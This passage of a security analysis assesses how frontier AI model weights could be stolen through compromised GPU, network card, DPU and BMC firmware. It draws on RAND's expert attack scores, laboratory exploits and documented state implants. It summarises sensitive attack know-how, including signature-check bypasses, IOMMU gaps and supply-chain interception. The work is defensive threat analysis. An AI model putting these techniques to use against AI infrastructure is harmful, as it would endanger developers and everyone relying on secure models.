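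Strictly applied, the rule would put defences against tampered GPUs at SL2, because both supply chain vectors that include GPUs score 2 for OC2. RAND adjusted its lists over several rounds of consultation, and the final lists are less strict. RAND recommends reviewing suppliers' security at SL2 but doesn't recommend auditing hardware code until SL4. The experts apparently did not expect a single professional with $10,000 to tamper with a GPU, despite the score for the broad category.

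The rule also treats an attack with a score of 1 as infeasible, although that score can mean a nearly one in five chance of success. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall odds, but the rule does not account for this.

### The vectors that only states can use

RAND highlights eight attack vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and its own employees might overlook them. RAND does not name the eight, and nine vectors fit the description in its published scores.

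| Attack vector | What the attacker does | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | Trains an agent who then gets hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Uses investments or legal pressure to force access | 3 | 5 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | Disables or deceives digital locks, alarms and cameras | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | Sends trained people who may use violence | 2 | 4 |
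| Side-channel attacks | Infers secrets from power use, radio emissions, sound or timing | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | Works out weights from a model's replies | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | Defeats the physical protections of a chip | 2 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoors in access control | Plants a weakness in a product or standard | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the building by force | 1 | 2 |

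The most likely explanation is that RAND left out military takeover, the only one of the nine that still scores 1 for OC4. The report's summary gives a rougher figure of about a dozen vectors infeasible for non-state attackers.

Three of the nine could involve a server's devices: side-channel attacks, backdoors and the penetration of hardware security. None scores above 3, even for OC5, while planting an employee, applying pressure through investors and getting past a building's locks all score 5. So even among methods that only states can use, the experts rated attacks on people, organisations and buildings as more feasible than attacks on hardware. Many consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel because weights are so large, although an attacker could use one to steal the key that decrypts them.

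### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. Their answers varied much more for OC4 and OC5, and for physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. RAND names side-channel attacks and zero-days at scale as especially contentious. Most experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about AI-specific attacks, and opinions on the difficulty of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

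Most of the vectors that could include firmware are in these contested areas. That makes a score of 5 for OC5 on services and equipment much less certain than a 5 on social engineering, even though the table shows the same number for both.

The experts also disagreed about what it would take to stop each attacker. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. For the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both positions would weaken the case for strict firmware defences. If the SL3 measures stop every attacker, the extra hardware measures at SL4 and SL5, RAND's two highest levels, are unnecessary. If no system can seriously hinder OC5, those measures would do little against the attackers best able to exploit firmware.

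Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND also describes a heated debate about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold weights. Supporters considered such limits very effective and compatible with normal use, while critics expected them to fail and to harm legitimate work.

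Experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of sound basic security infrastructure and confidential computing. RAND judged confidential computing promising but not ready for production in mid-2024. Adopting it would make firmware bugs more valuable to attackers, because the secrecy of the weights would then depend partly on firmware.

### What expert opinion can establish

RAND warns that its scores may understate the threat. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. States can also stay ahead of public research for a long time. Academics published a code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it then.

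The best reason to ask experts for estimates like these is that some have access to secret information and may know of operations that outsiders can't study. But outsiders can't check the scores or tell which ones reflect knowledge of real operations and which reflect guesswork. Only six of the 32 experts came from government national security work.

Expert scores like these are good evidence of which routes informed people consider easy, particularly where the experts agree. They measure the chance that a single operation succeeds, so they are poor evidence of how often attackers use a route. None of the 190 scores RAND published estimates how likely an attacker is to steal weights by compromising the firmware of a GPU, a network card or a DPU, because the experts weren't asked.

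### A second round on algorithmic insights

RAND ran a similar exercise in 2025 on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and published the report in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May and ten separately, and followed up with eight interviews. This time RAND did count hardware specialists. Three participants had expertise in hardware security and one in supply chain attacks.

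It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights, such as drawing information out of researchers in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The list omits zero-days at scale and deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain, two of the vectors from 2024 that could include firmware. It adds radio attacks on network equipment. In 2017, for example, researchers found a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips that let an attacker run code on a phone without logging in or any action by the owner. The flaw affected billions of devices, but servers in data centres generally use wired network cards, which this kind of radio attack can't reach.

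The most relevant finding is that participants in 2025 considered hardware supply chain attacks substantially harder than software ones for OC1 and OC2. They rated software supply chain attacks as feasible even for amateurs, but reasoned that hardware attacks take physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence, which most amateurs lack. In 2024, the vectors for equipment and for outside code had identical scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. The 2025 finding supports the suspicion that the 2024 equipment score mostly reflected software and other easy targets. The published findings don't make this comparison for OC3 to OC5, where it would be more useful.

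The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 the experts estimated a probability of success. In 2025 they answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high 2025 score presumably means that many experts said yes, not that an attack was likely to succeed. The full scores are also hard to find, because the report refers readers to its Appendix D, which its contents page lists as covering how to divide information into compartments.

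The participants in 2025 worried most about human intelligence, partly because of the subject, since people can pass on know-how far more easily than weights. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A different mix of experts in 2024 might therefore have produced different scores for hardware attacks.

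RAND does not appear to have published new scores for weight theft since 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build on the original security levels for weights. RAND marked seven of its 38 attack vectors as likely to change very quickly (social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks), but it did not mark zero-days. AI systems such as Claude Mythos Preview have since become very good at finding software flaws, so the low scores for OC1 and OC2 attackers on individual zero-days are probably out of date. The change may be smaller for closed firmware, because an attacker has to obtain and decode it before an AI system can search it for bugs.

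## What laboratory research has shown about GPU, NIC and DPU firmware

RAND's experts did not estimate how hard it would be to attack the firmware of a GPU or network card, but researchers have been attacking such devices for well over a decade. Seven results, on network cards, a DPU, GPUs and a BMC, show most clearly what firmware attacks can do. The important details of each are what access the attacker starts with, whether the attack defeats signature checks, whether control survives a restart, which memory the attacker can reach, whether data can leave the machine, and whether the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

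### Network cards

In 2010 researchers at ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, took over a Broadcom network card just by sending it packets. Duflot, Perez and colleagues found a bug in the card's remote management function, which lets administrators restart a PC over the network (*Can you still trust your network card?*). The card reads management messages before it passes anything to the operating system, so security software on the PC could not block the attack.

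An attacker in control of the card could read and redirect all the PC's traffic and use DMA to read and write the PC's memory. In their demonstration, the researchers used this access to open a remote command line on the PC. They added that an attacker could keep the card compromised after a restart by rewriting its stored firmware.

The attack worked only on some machines. Broadcom said ten chip models were vulnerable, but only with secure remote management switched on, which might not be the usual setting (CERT/CC, 2010). It gave PC manufacturers corrected firmware. Duflot and colleagues agreed that few cards supported the function and fewer had it enabled, but they expected more such flaws because newer management systems were far more complex.

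NVIDIA's current network cards have had serious flaws too. In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two in its ConnectX cards and BlueField DPUs, CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, an attacker with access to a virtual function (a slice of the card that a server assigns to one virtual machine) might be able to use the second flaw to run code on the device. The flaw has a severity score of 9 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of the first flaw, which has the same description and score, and lists the firmware versions that fix it.

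The attacker in this case does not need control of the host. On a server shared by several customers, any of them might be able to attack the card from inside their own virtual machine. A frontier developer that has whole servers to itself exposes the card to far fewer people, but an intruder in one of its virtual machines could still try to take over the card, and with it the rest of the server's traffic.

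NVIDIA's records describe possible effects but include no demonstration. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) gives a predicted chance of exploitation below 1% and notes that the flaw is not on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The prediction covers attackers in general, so it is a poor guide to state operations.

Other recent flaws are harder to exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a flaw in the management interface of the same product lines that lets an attacker who already has high privileges run code. Its severity score is 6.7. A month earlier, NVIDIA had fixed a group of flaws in its AI and network products, the worst of them in BlueField. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* found no reports of attacks using them. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists another set of updates from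 28 July 2026.

Fixes can take months to reach servers. *DSA-2026-121* (2026), the server manufacturer Dell's advisory on the October 2025 flaw, was first issued in March 2026, more than four months after the disclosure. It covers ConnectX cards but refers owners of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 DPUs to NVIDIA. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), an account of how a large cloud company built its own network card, reports that a serious firmware bug in a card from one of the company's suppliers took 52 weeks to resolve.

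### A bootkit on a BlueField DPU

A bootkit is malicious code that runs as a machine starts, before its operating system loads. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Lyakhov and Michael of the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what they call the first known DPU bootkit. They bypassed Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, then used DMA from the DPU to attack the host server.

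The DPU checks signatures in a chain that starts with code in read-only memory. NVIDIA states that there should be "no way to interrupt or bypass" this root of trust while the device runs. Secure Boot comes late in this chain, and NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* says it blocks boot loaders and operating system files without a valid signature. An attacker who bypasses Secure Boot can run unapproved code on the DPU's general-purpose processors, but has not necessarily broken the read-only code or become able to forge NVIDIA's signature.

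Even so, this may be the most relevant result for AI data centres, because BlueField-3 is a current product and many operators rely on DPUs to protect their servers. Reinstalling the host's operating system would not remove a bootkit from the DPU. The talk's abstract does not include what access the researchers started with or whether NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. If they needed administrator rights on the DPU, the bootkit is mainly a way to stay hidden after a break-in, but if control of the host was enough, it is a more serious threat to operators who rely on the DPU to stay secure when the host is compromised.

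### The control processors inside GPUs

Since the late 2000s, NVIDIA has used a family of small processors called Falcon to control its GPUs. In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) replaced the firmware of a Falcon in a Tesla C2075, an older NVIDIA GPU for computing. They assumed an attacker who had control of the server's operating system for a short time. Their firmware could read and write both GPU memory and the server's memory, and they used it to give administrator rights to an ordinary program.

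The researchers found no trace of the attack in the server's memory or in GPU memory, and the one tool they could find for examining GPU memory did not detect it either. The firmware needed no helper program on the server, and after some tuning it did not slow down a graphics test. This is the best published evidence that GPU firmware can hide an attacker who has already broken in.

Zhu and colleagues had two advantages that an attacker would not have today. Their GPU accepted unsigned firmware, and they carried out the full attack with an open-source driver and firmware. With NVIDIA's own firmware, they showed only that they could insert simple code. The driver also reloads this firmware each time the GPU starts, so an attacker would have to insert the malicious code again. NVIDIA began requiring signatures two GPU generations later, with Maxwell, and the researchers expected this to complicate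 or prevent their attack.

Other researchers later defeated the signature check on a Falcon that works as a security processor in the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) describes the attack. Earlier flaws had already given them full control of the console's main processors, and they used that control to study the Falcon from outside. They eventually ran their own code in the Falcon's most trusted mode and recovered the key that NVIDIA used to sign its firmware. The same attack gave them a separate signing key for the Falcon that manages the GPU's power.

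Firmware in this mode has "access to pretty much everything on the chip", according to Linux kernel documentation. hexkyz and SciresM say the underlying flaw is in the hardware of every Falcon with a built-in cryptographic unit, so NVIDIA can't fix it in chips already sold. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) also reports running code in a high-security mode of the Nintendo Switch's security co-processor. In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, plutooo reports extracting the co-processor's root keys.

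Part of the damage occurred because this Falcon supports only AES, a cipher that uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. Each chip therefore contained the secret an attacker needed to sign hostile firmware. A BlueField DPU stores only the fingerprint of a public key, which an attacker can't use to sign firmware.

hexkyz and SciresM estimate that they spent a combined 300 to 400 hours on the last stage, in February 2019. For one person that is eight to ten working weeks, which is close to RAND's OC2 category. They did it without ever being able to read the code they were attacking. But they built on more than a year of earlier work, on years of research by the volunteers behind an open-source NVIDIA driver, and on a cheap device that they could crash as often as they liked.

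Hobbyists have also attacked the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card itself. OSnews reports that two independently developed tools bypass NVIDIA's VBIOS signature check on consumer GeForce cards up to the Turing generation. The tools let users write an unapproved file to the card, but the card may still refuse to start with it because the Falcon runs its own checks.

The fourth GPU result concerns designs, similar to confidential computing, that researchers had proposed to keep some GPU memory secret from a phone's operating system. *MOLE* (2025) describes an attack on such designs for Mali GPUs, which Arm develops mainly for phones. According to *FAARM* (2025), which summarises the attack and proposes a defence, the designs did not verify the firmware of the GPU's control processor, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could load hostile firmware, copy protected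 data out of GPU memory and alter the results of the GPU's computations.

NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on firmware in the same way, but NVIDIA's GPUs verify their firmware, so the Mali attack doesn't carry over directly. The attack does show what would happen if that verification failed, because keeping the operating system out of the protected memory gave no protection once the firmware was hostile.

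### A BMC flaw that attackers have used

The firmware company AMI supplies MegaRAC, BMC software that many server manufacturers use. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login over the network. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that an attacker can make the BMC treat an outside request as coming from the server itself. The attacker then has control below the operating system.

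NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 other flaws in AMI's firmware and nine working exploits, one of which ran code on the BMC before any login. From the BMC, NVIDIA's security researchers opened a command line on the host without any of its passwords. They could also change settings stored in the host's start-up firmware, for example to turn off Secure Boot. AMI's firmware lacked several standard protections against such exploits. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI for patching and noted that the firmware is widely used across the industry, including in NVIDIA's own systems.

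Attackers have apparently used CVE-2024-54085 outside the laboratory. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record, lists 16 July as the deadline for action. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

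The public evidence for this exploitation is thin. CISA's alert does not identify a victim or an attacker, or describe what anyone did with the access. *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in GCVE's vulnerability database, gives 80% confidence in successful exploitation and lists use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, but its source is CISA's catalogue, so it adds no independent confirmation. Eclypsium sees the listing as proof that attackers are shifting towards such components, but it sells protection for them. CISA is a credible source and probably has evidence that it can't publish. Its listing supports the claim that someone has exploited a BMC flaw, but does not connect the attacks to AI developers.

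### Comparing the results

The table compares the seven results. A dash marks a point that the published accounts leave open.

| Device | Starting access | Signature checks defeated | Control after a restart | Memory reached | Data sent out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom network card (Duflot and colleagues) | Network packets, if remote management is on | Not needed; bug in genuine firmware | Possible by rewriting stored firmware | Host | Yes | Yes |
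| NVIDIA Tesla C2075 (Zhu and colleagues) | Brief host control | None to defeat | No | GPU and host | – | Signing in later GPUs |
| Falcon in the Tegra X1 (hexkyz and SciresM) | Full control of the console | Yes | No, but repeatable on every start | The console's memory | – | Impossible in existing chips |
| Arm Mali GPU (*MOLE*) | Control of the operating system | None to defeat | Only if the host reloads the hostile file | Protected GPU memory | To the host | Defence proposed |
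| BlueField-3 (Lyakhov and Michael) | – | Yes, Secure Boot | Yes | Host | – | – |
| ConnectX and BlueField, 2026 flaws (INCIBE) | A user in a virtual machine | Not needed; bug in genuine firmware | – | – | – | Yes |
| AMI BMC, CVE-2024-54085 (Eclypsium) | Network access to the BMC | Not needed; login bypass | – | Host, by taking it over | – | AMI issued an advisory |

All three GPU attacks require the attacker to already control the host or have equivalent access. The attacks that require less access target network cards and the BMC, which is expected because those devices have to handle data from outside the server. This difference matters because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker who already has the access it would provide.

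Only the Falcon and BlueField-3 researchers defeated a signature check on the device. In the other five cases, the device had no such check or a bug in genuine firmware was enough. Signing would make the Tesla attack much harder on a later GPU, but it would not have stopped the 2010 attack or attacks using the 2026 network card flaws.

### Whether the IOMMU contains a hostile device

The IOMMU, which limits which memory addresses a device can access, is the main defence against a hostile network card or DPU that tries to read host memory. Duflot and colleagues recommended using one in 2010 because, without it, their network card could reach any part of the PC's memory.

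Operators do not always use the IOMMU fully. *From ASIC to Fleet* describes a bug in the cloud company's own network card firmware that occasionally wrote data to the wrong address. The company ran the IOMMU in passthrough mode for many workloads, which does not translate device addresses. Some of the stray writes therefore landed in valid host memory and silently corrupted it. A stricter setting could have caught them as faults. Hostile firmware on the same card could have written to host memory deliberately.

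A strict IOMMU setting may also fail. Zhu and colleagues found ways around the IOMMU even in the mode experts considered most secure. Their attacker already controlled the operating system, which configures the IOMMU, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who controls only a network card.

AI servers add another path. Zhu and colleagues describe GPUDirect RDMA, an NVIDIA feature that lets a GPU and a network card exchange data without going through the CPU. They note that it would remove the need for altered GPU firmware in an older attack by Arrigo Triulzi, which combined hostile firmware on a network card and a GPU to reach a computer's memory. A hostile network card in a server with this feature might be able to read whatever GPU memory the system has opened to it. The share of the weights exposed this way would depend on the configuration, and none of the seven results tests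 it.

### Driver bugs and disturbed memory

News reports about "GPU attacks" often confuse firmware flaws with two other problems. One is bugs in the driver, which runs on the server's CPU as part of the operating system. Zhu and colleagues also altered NVIDIA's driver so that a GPU program could read any of the server's memory. That attack does not change the GPU's firmware, and an operator can look for it with ordinary tools that check the operating system.

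Rowhammer is a technique in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how a program can use it to flip bits in the tables that control access to GPU memory. The researchers then wrote to both GPU and CPU memory, altered AI models, stole cryptographic keys and gained administrator rights on the server. Part of the attack relied on a bug in how NVIDIA's driver handles messages from the GSP, the GPU's main control processor. The faulty code is in the driver, not the GSP.

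Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes a report on two similar attacks by separate teams, one called GDDRHammer. Both gained full control of a server's memory through NVIDIA cards of the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. They worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which the report describes as the default. Many graphics cards use GDDR memory, while NVIDIA's main GPUs for training large models use HBM. *GPUBreach* reports tests of its exploit on several GPUs with simulated bit flips, but real flips and a completed attack on only one.

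These attacks arguably come closer to threatening model weights than the firmware research does, because they start from an ordinary GPU program and reach models in GPU memory. Signed firmware does not stop them. Counting them would overstate firmware risk, but a security plan that covered only firmware would miss them.

### From older chips to current accelerators

None of the seven results is a compromise of the firmware in an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. The published attacks on NVIDIA's GPU control processors were on a games console and a GPU made before NVIDIA required signed firmware, and NVIDIA has since changed the design. In 2016 it presented plans to move its security hardware to RISC-V, an open processor design. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, an Ampere GPU used several Falcon control processors to verify its firmware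 at start-up. From Hopper onwards, the chain of start-up checks begins with the Foundation Security Processor, which finishes its own checks before the driver loads.

The Falcon flaw therefore may not work on the first check in a Hopper GPU. But the new design also lacks a long record of surviving outside attacks. Few researchers can afford a data-centre GPU that they might destroy, and renting one from a cloud company does not give them the physical access or control of the host that hexkyz and SciresM had. *MOLE* notes that NVIDIA has released few details about the GSP or the processor that runs much of confidential mode. Closed code also makes the research harder.

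Gu and colleagues are among the few outsiders to have closely examined the H100's confidential mode. They found that message headers between the driver and the GSP stay unencrypted, and that the timing of memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP could leak information. Neither finding gives an attacker control of the GSP. Other researchers have attacked attestation through physical access to the hardware, which is a different kind of threat.

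Publication also lags behind discovery. hexkyz and SciresM broke the Falcon in February 2019 and published their method in November 2021. A state that found a flaw in current GPU firmware would have reason to wait longer before publishing it, or to never publish it. The lack of a public break in an H100's firmware is therefore only modest evidence that no one has broken it.

A working exploit for a current device would be only part of a theft. A thief who used the 2026 ConnectX flaws would still have to get into a virtual machine on the right server, reach unencrypted weights despite the IOMMU, and send terabytes past the developer's network monitoring. No one has carried out that whole sequence in published research, either against a frontier model or on a test server set up like those that run one.

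## What states have done with firmware in other devices

Intruders have put hostile firmware into victims' hard drives, PCs, server management chips and firewalls. Security researchers call such hidden code an implant. States ran, or probably ran, most of the known operations. In most cases the intruders got in by an easier method and then used firmware to keep their access.

### The Equation Group's hard drives

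Every hard drive has a small controller with its own firmware, which handles all reading and writing. *Equation Group*, published by the Russian security company Kaspersky in February 2015, describes two modules that a group of hackers built to replace that firmware. It reports that the modules have timestamps from 2010 and 2013. The 2010 module could reprogram six categories of drive and the 2013 module twelve, including drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Samsung and Toshiba. The modules ran on Windows, identified a disk by its serial number and sent it commands, many of them undocumented and specific to one manufacturer. The new firmware survived reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it gave the group a hidden storage area on the disk.

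By that stage the group controlled the computer. It infected victims' computers through compromised websites, USB sticks and CDs. A small program first checked whether the victim was worth spying on, and confirmed targets then received the full spying software. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including governments, telecommunications companies and nuclear researchers, but found the hard-drive module on only a few of their machines.

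Kaspersky attributes this rarity partly to cost, because each drive model is different and an attacker needs the manufacturer's internal documentation. The EFF, a US digital rights group, could not tell whether the manufacturers had cooperated. Kaspersky's count of infected drives may be too low because it relied on finding the Windows modules. If the attackers deleted a module after using it, the infected drive would be very hard to spot.

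Kaspersky found the group by accident while studying a computer in the Middle East that carried malware from five other espionage campaigns. Its researchers noticed a module that did not belong to any of them. The older hard-drive module was more than four and a half years old when Kaspersky described it publicly.

Kaspersky does not name a government, but strong circumstantial evidence points to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group used two zero-days before they appeared in Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. A leaked NSA catalogue of spying tools, which Der Spiegel published in December 2013, also lists IRATEMONK, an implant that hides in hard-drive firmware to survive on a computer.

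### Implants in PCs and servers

UEFI is the firmware that starts a computer's main processor and loads its operating system. In September 2018 the Slovak security company ESET announced the first UEFI implant found on a victim's computer. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) attributes it to Sednit, a group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, which the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's military intelligence agency.

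The group installed the implant with a tool that ran on the victim's PC, so the group already had a high level of control over that PC. ESET says the tool worked only if the protections on the firmware's memory chip were vulnerable or misconfigured. Once installed, the implant survived a Windows reinstallation and a hard drive replacement. ESET confirmed at least one successful installation.

The iLOBleed case is more relevant to AI servers because it involved BMCs. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported that it had been finding an implant in the BMCs of HP servers at Iranian organisations since 2020. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the implant blocked firmware updates while showing administrators a fake success page. The attackers used it to erase the servers' disks repeatedly, so that a reinstalled server would lose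 its data again.

Investigators do not know how the attackers got in. They may have exploited old BMC firmware directly or taken over the server first. HPE (2022), which made the servers, says that the flaw affected only the fourth generation of its BMC and that it released a fix in 2017. Eclypsium notes that the affected servers lacked a hardware root of trust.

No one has firmly attributed iLOBleed. Amnpardaz inferred from the malware's cost that a well-resourced group was behind it. SecurityWeek reports that people suspect the United States and Israel of earlier sophisticated attacks on Iran, but that isn't evidence about who was responsible for iLOBleed. Amnpardaz also considered it a blunder to use such expensive malware for destruction, because destruction makes discovery more likely. The fake update page was another mistake, because it copied an old design that HP had since changed.

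### Cisco's firewalls

The most recent large case involves firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. In May 2025 several government agencies asked Cisco for help with attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls (Cisco, 2025). The attackers exploited multiple zero-days in the firewalls' software. Two of these flaws together let anyone on the internet take full control of a firewall without a password if its web-based remote access service was switched on. The attackers also disabled logging and deliberately crashed devices to obstruct investigators.

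On some firewalls, they then altered the firmware that starts the device. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), an analysis by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the result as a bootkit that survives restarts and firmware upgrades. The bootkit waited for a disguised login request containing a second program, LINE VIPER, which it then loaded into memory. LINE VIPER could secretly record network traffic, let the attackers' devices skip authentication, collect the commands that administrators typed, and suppress selected log entries.

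All the firewalls found with altered firmware were models that predate Cisco's use of Secure Boot. NCSC dates these models to 2012. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency order to US federal agencies in September 2025, called the campaign widespread and said the attackers had been able to alter this firmware since at least 2024. It added that Secure Boot on Cisco's newer Firepower models would detect the change.

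The attackers found another way to stay on the newer models. In April 2026 the US and UK agencies disclosed Firestarter, a backdoor that CISA discovered on a federal agency's Firepower device after noticing suspicious connections. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that the attackers installed it before the agency applied Cisco's September 2025 patches. It survived the patches, and in March 2026 the attackers used it to reinstall LINE VIPER.

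Cisco locates Firestarter in the device's base operating system, so it is not a firmware implant. Cutting the power removes it, but it can survive an ordinary restart. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research team, says it copies itself to a backup location when the restart begins and then arranges to run again.

This case is the best real-world evidence that signed firmware makes a difference. The group altered the firmware on devices without start-up checks, but investigators found signs of the group only in the operating system on devices that had them. The group kept its access for about six months, however, so the checks hindered it much less than a defender might hope. It may also have firmware implants on newer device models that nobody has found.

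Cisco Talos attributes Firestarter to UAT-4356, the group it blames for ArcaneDoor, a state-sponsored espionage campaign from early 2024. Cisco and CISA have not named a state. CyberScoop reports that the security company Censys linked ArcaneDoor to China after finding connections to major Chinese networks and Chinese-developed anti-censorship software. The connections suggest Chinese involvement, but an attacker from another country could use the same networks and software.

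The United States had apparently targeted the same product line years earlier. The leaked NSA catalogue lists JETPLOW, a firmware implant for Cisco's ASA firewalls and their predecessors.

### Tampering before delivery

A spy who intercepts a device before it reaches the customer does not need to break into the customer's network first. The Equation Group appears to have done this with CDs. Some participants in a scientific conference in Houston later received a disc of the proceedings by post. Kaspersky found that the disc installed the group's malware, which was ordinary software rather than firmware. Kaspersky doubts that the organisers were involved but does not know how the group tampered with the discs.

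The NSA has intercepted network equipment too. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on to the buyers. One implant connected back to the NSA after several months and gave the agency access to the target's network. The newsletter does not make clear whether the implants were firmware or extra hardware. The attribution is very strong because the account comes from the agency itself.

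Outsiders can also get hold of AI hardware in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes thieves stealing equipment worth hundreds of millions. This is ordinary theft for resale, and a missing shipment is obvious. Spying is harder because the tampered device has to be returned on time and without visible damage.

### The disputed Supermicro report

The most famous story of tampering before delivery may not be true. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed sources, reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the US company Supermicro. According to the article, the chips gave attackers a way into the servers, and the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

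Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and the NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware.

Bloomberg stood by the article. In February 2021 it published a second one, which alleged a longer pattern of Chinese tampering with Supermicro products, including their start-up firmware, and a secret US investigation into the tampering. Supermicro denied this as well.

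Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards since Bloomberg's 2018 story. The boards supposedly went to many companies with skilled security teams and strong reasons to look for them, so the lack of a specimen is strong evidence against the story. Some of the officials who spoke to Bloomberg may have been describing real suspicions or smaller incidents. The NSA newsletter shows that states do tamper with equipment before delivery, but it does not support Bloomberg's claims about Supermicro, which should not count as a known case.

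### Comparing the operations

In the table, "time hidden" is the time between the earliest known sign of the implant or method and its public disclosure, so it is a minimum. A dash means that the published accounts do not establish the answer.

| Operation | Made public | Device | First way in | What the implant added | Time hidden | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group | February 2015 | Hard drives | Websites, USB sticks and CDs | Survival of reinstallation, hidden storage | More than four and a half years | NSA; strong circumstantial evidence |
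| LoJax | September 2018 | PC start-up firmware | Existing control of the PC | Survival of reinstallation and a new hard drive | – | Russian military intelligence; fairly strong |
| iLOBleed | December 2021 | BMCs in HP servers | Unknown | Survival of reinstallation and firmware updates | One to two years | None |
| Cisco ASA firewalls | September 2025 | Start-up firmware | Zero-days in ordinary software | Survival of restarts and upgrades | At least nine months | A state; weak evidence for China |
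| NSA interception | May 2014 | Servers and routers | Diverted deliveries | A way into the target's network | About four years | NSA; very strong |

The intruders in the Equation, LoJax and Cisco cases controlled the machine before they modified its firmware. Modifying it let them stay, and in some cases hide. The NSA's interceptions are the only case in which an implant clearly provided the initial access.

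State hackers can also keep access to systems for a long time without compromising firmware. CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint US and Canadian analysis, assesses that hackers working for the Chinese state use BRICKSTORM for long-term persistence. BRICKSTORM is ordinary malware that Mandiant found in long intrusions.

### Implants in GPUs, network cards and DPUs

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an implant found in the firmware of a data-centre accelerator, network card or DPU outside a laboratory. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an attack that NVIDIA and Eclypsium staged in October 2026 to demonstrate how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning while conventional security tools missed it.

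The closest real cases involve other parts. AI servers have BMCs, so iLOBleed is direct evidence that attackers have used one kind of device firmware that these servers contain. The leaked NSA catalogue also lists FIREWALK, an implant built into an Ethernet socket that can copy network traffic and inject more. It could do some of what hostile network card firmware could do, but it is added hardware rather than altered firmware.

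The lack of a known GPU implant is weak evidence that none exists. NVIDIA began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so it has been in use for less time than the Equation Group's older module stayed hidden from the public. Hard drive and firewall firmware was also easier for researchers to examine. Cisco's engineers could extract firmware from infected firewalls and knew what it should contain, whereas outsiders know little about the firmware in an NVIDIA GPU.

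### How far the cases apply to accelerators

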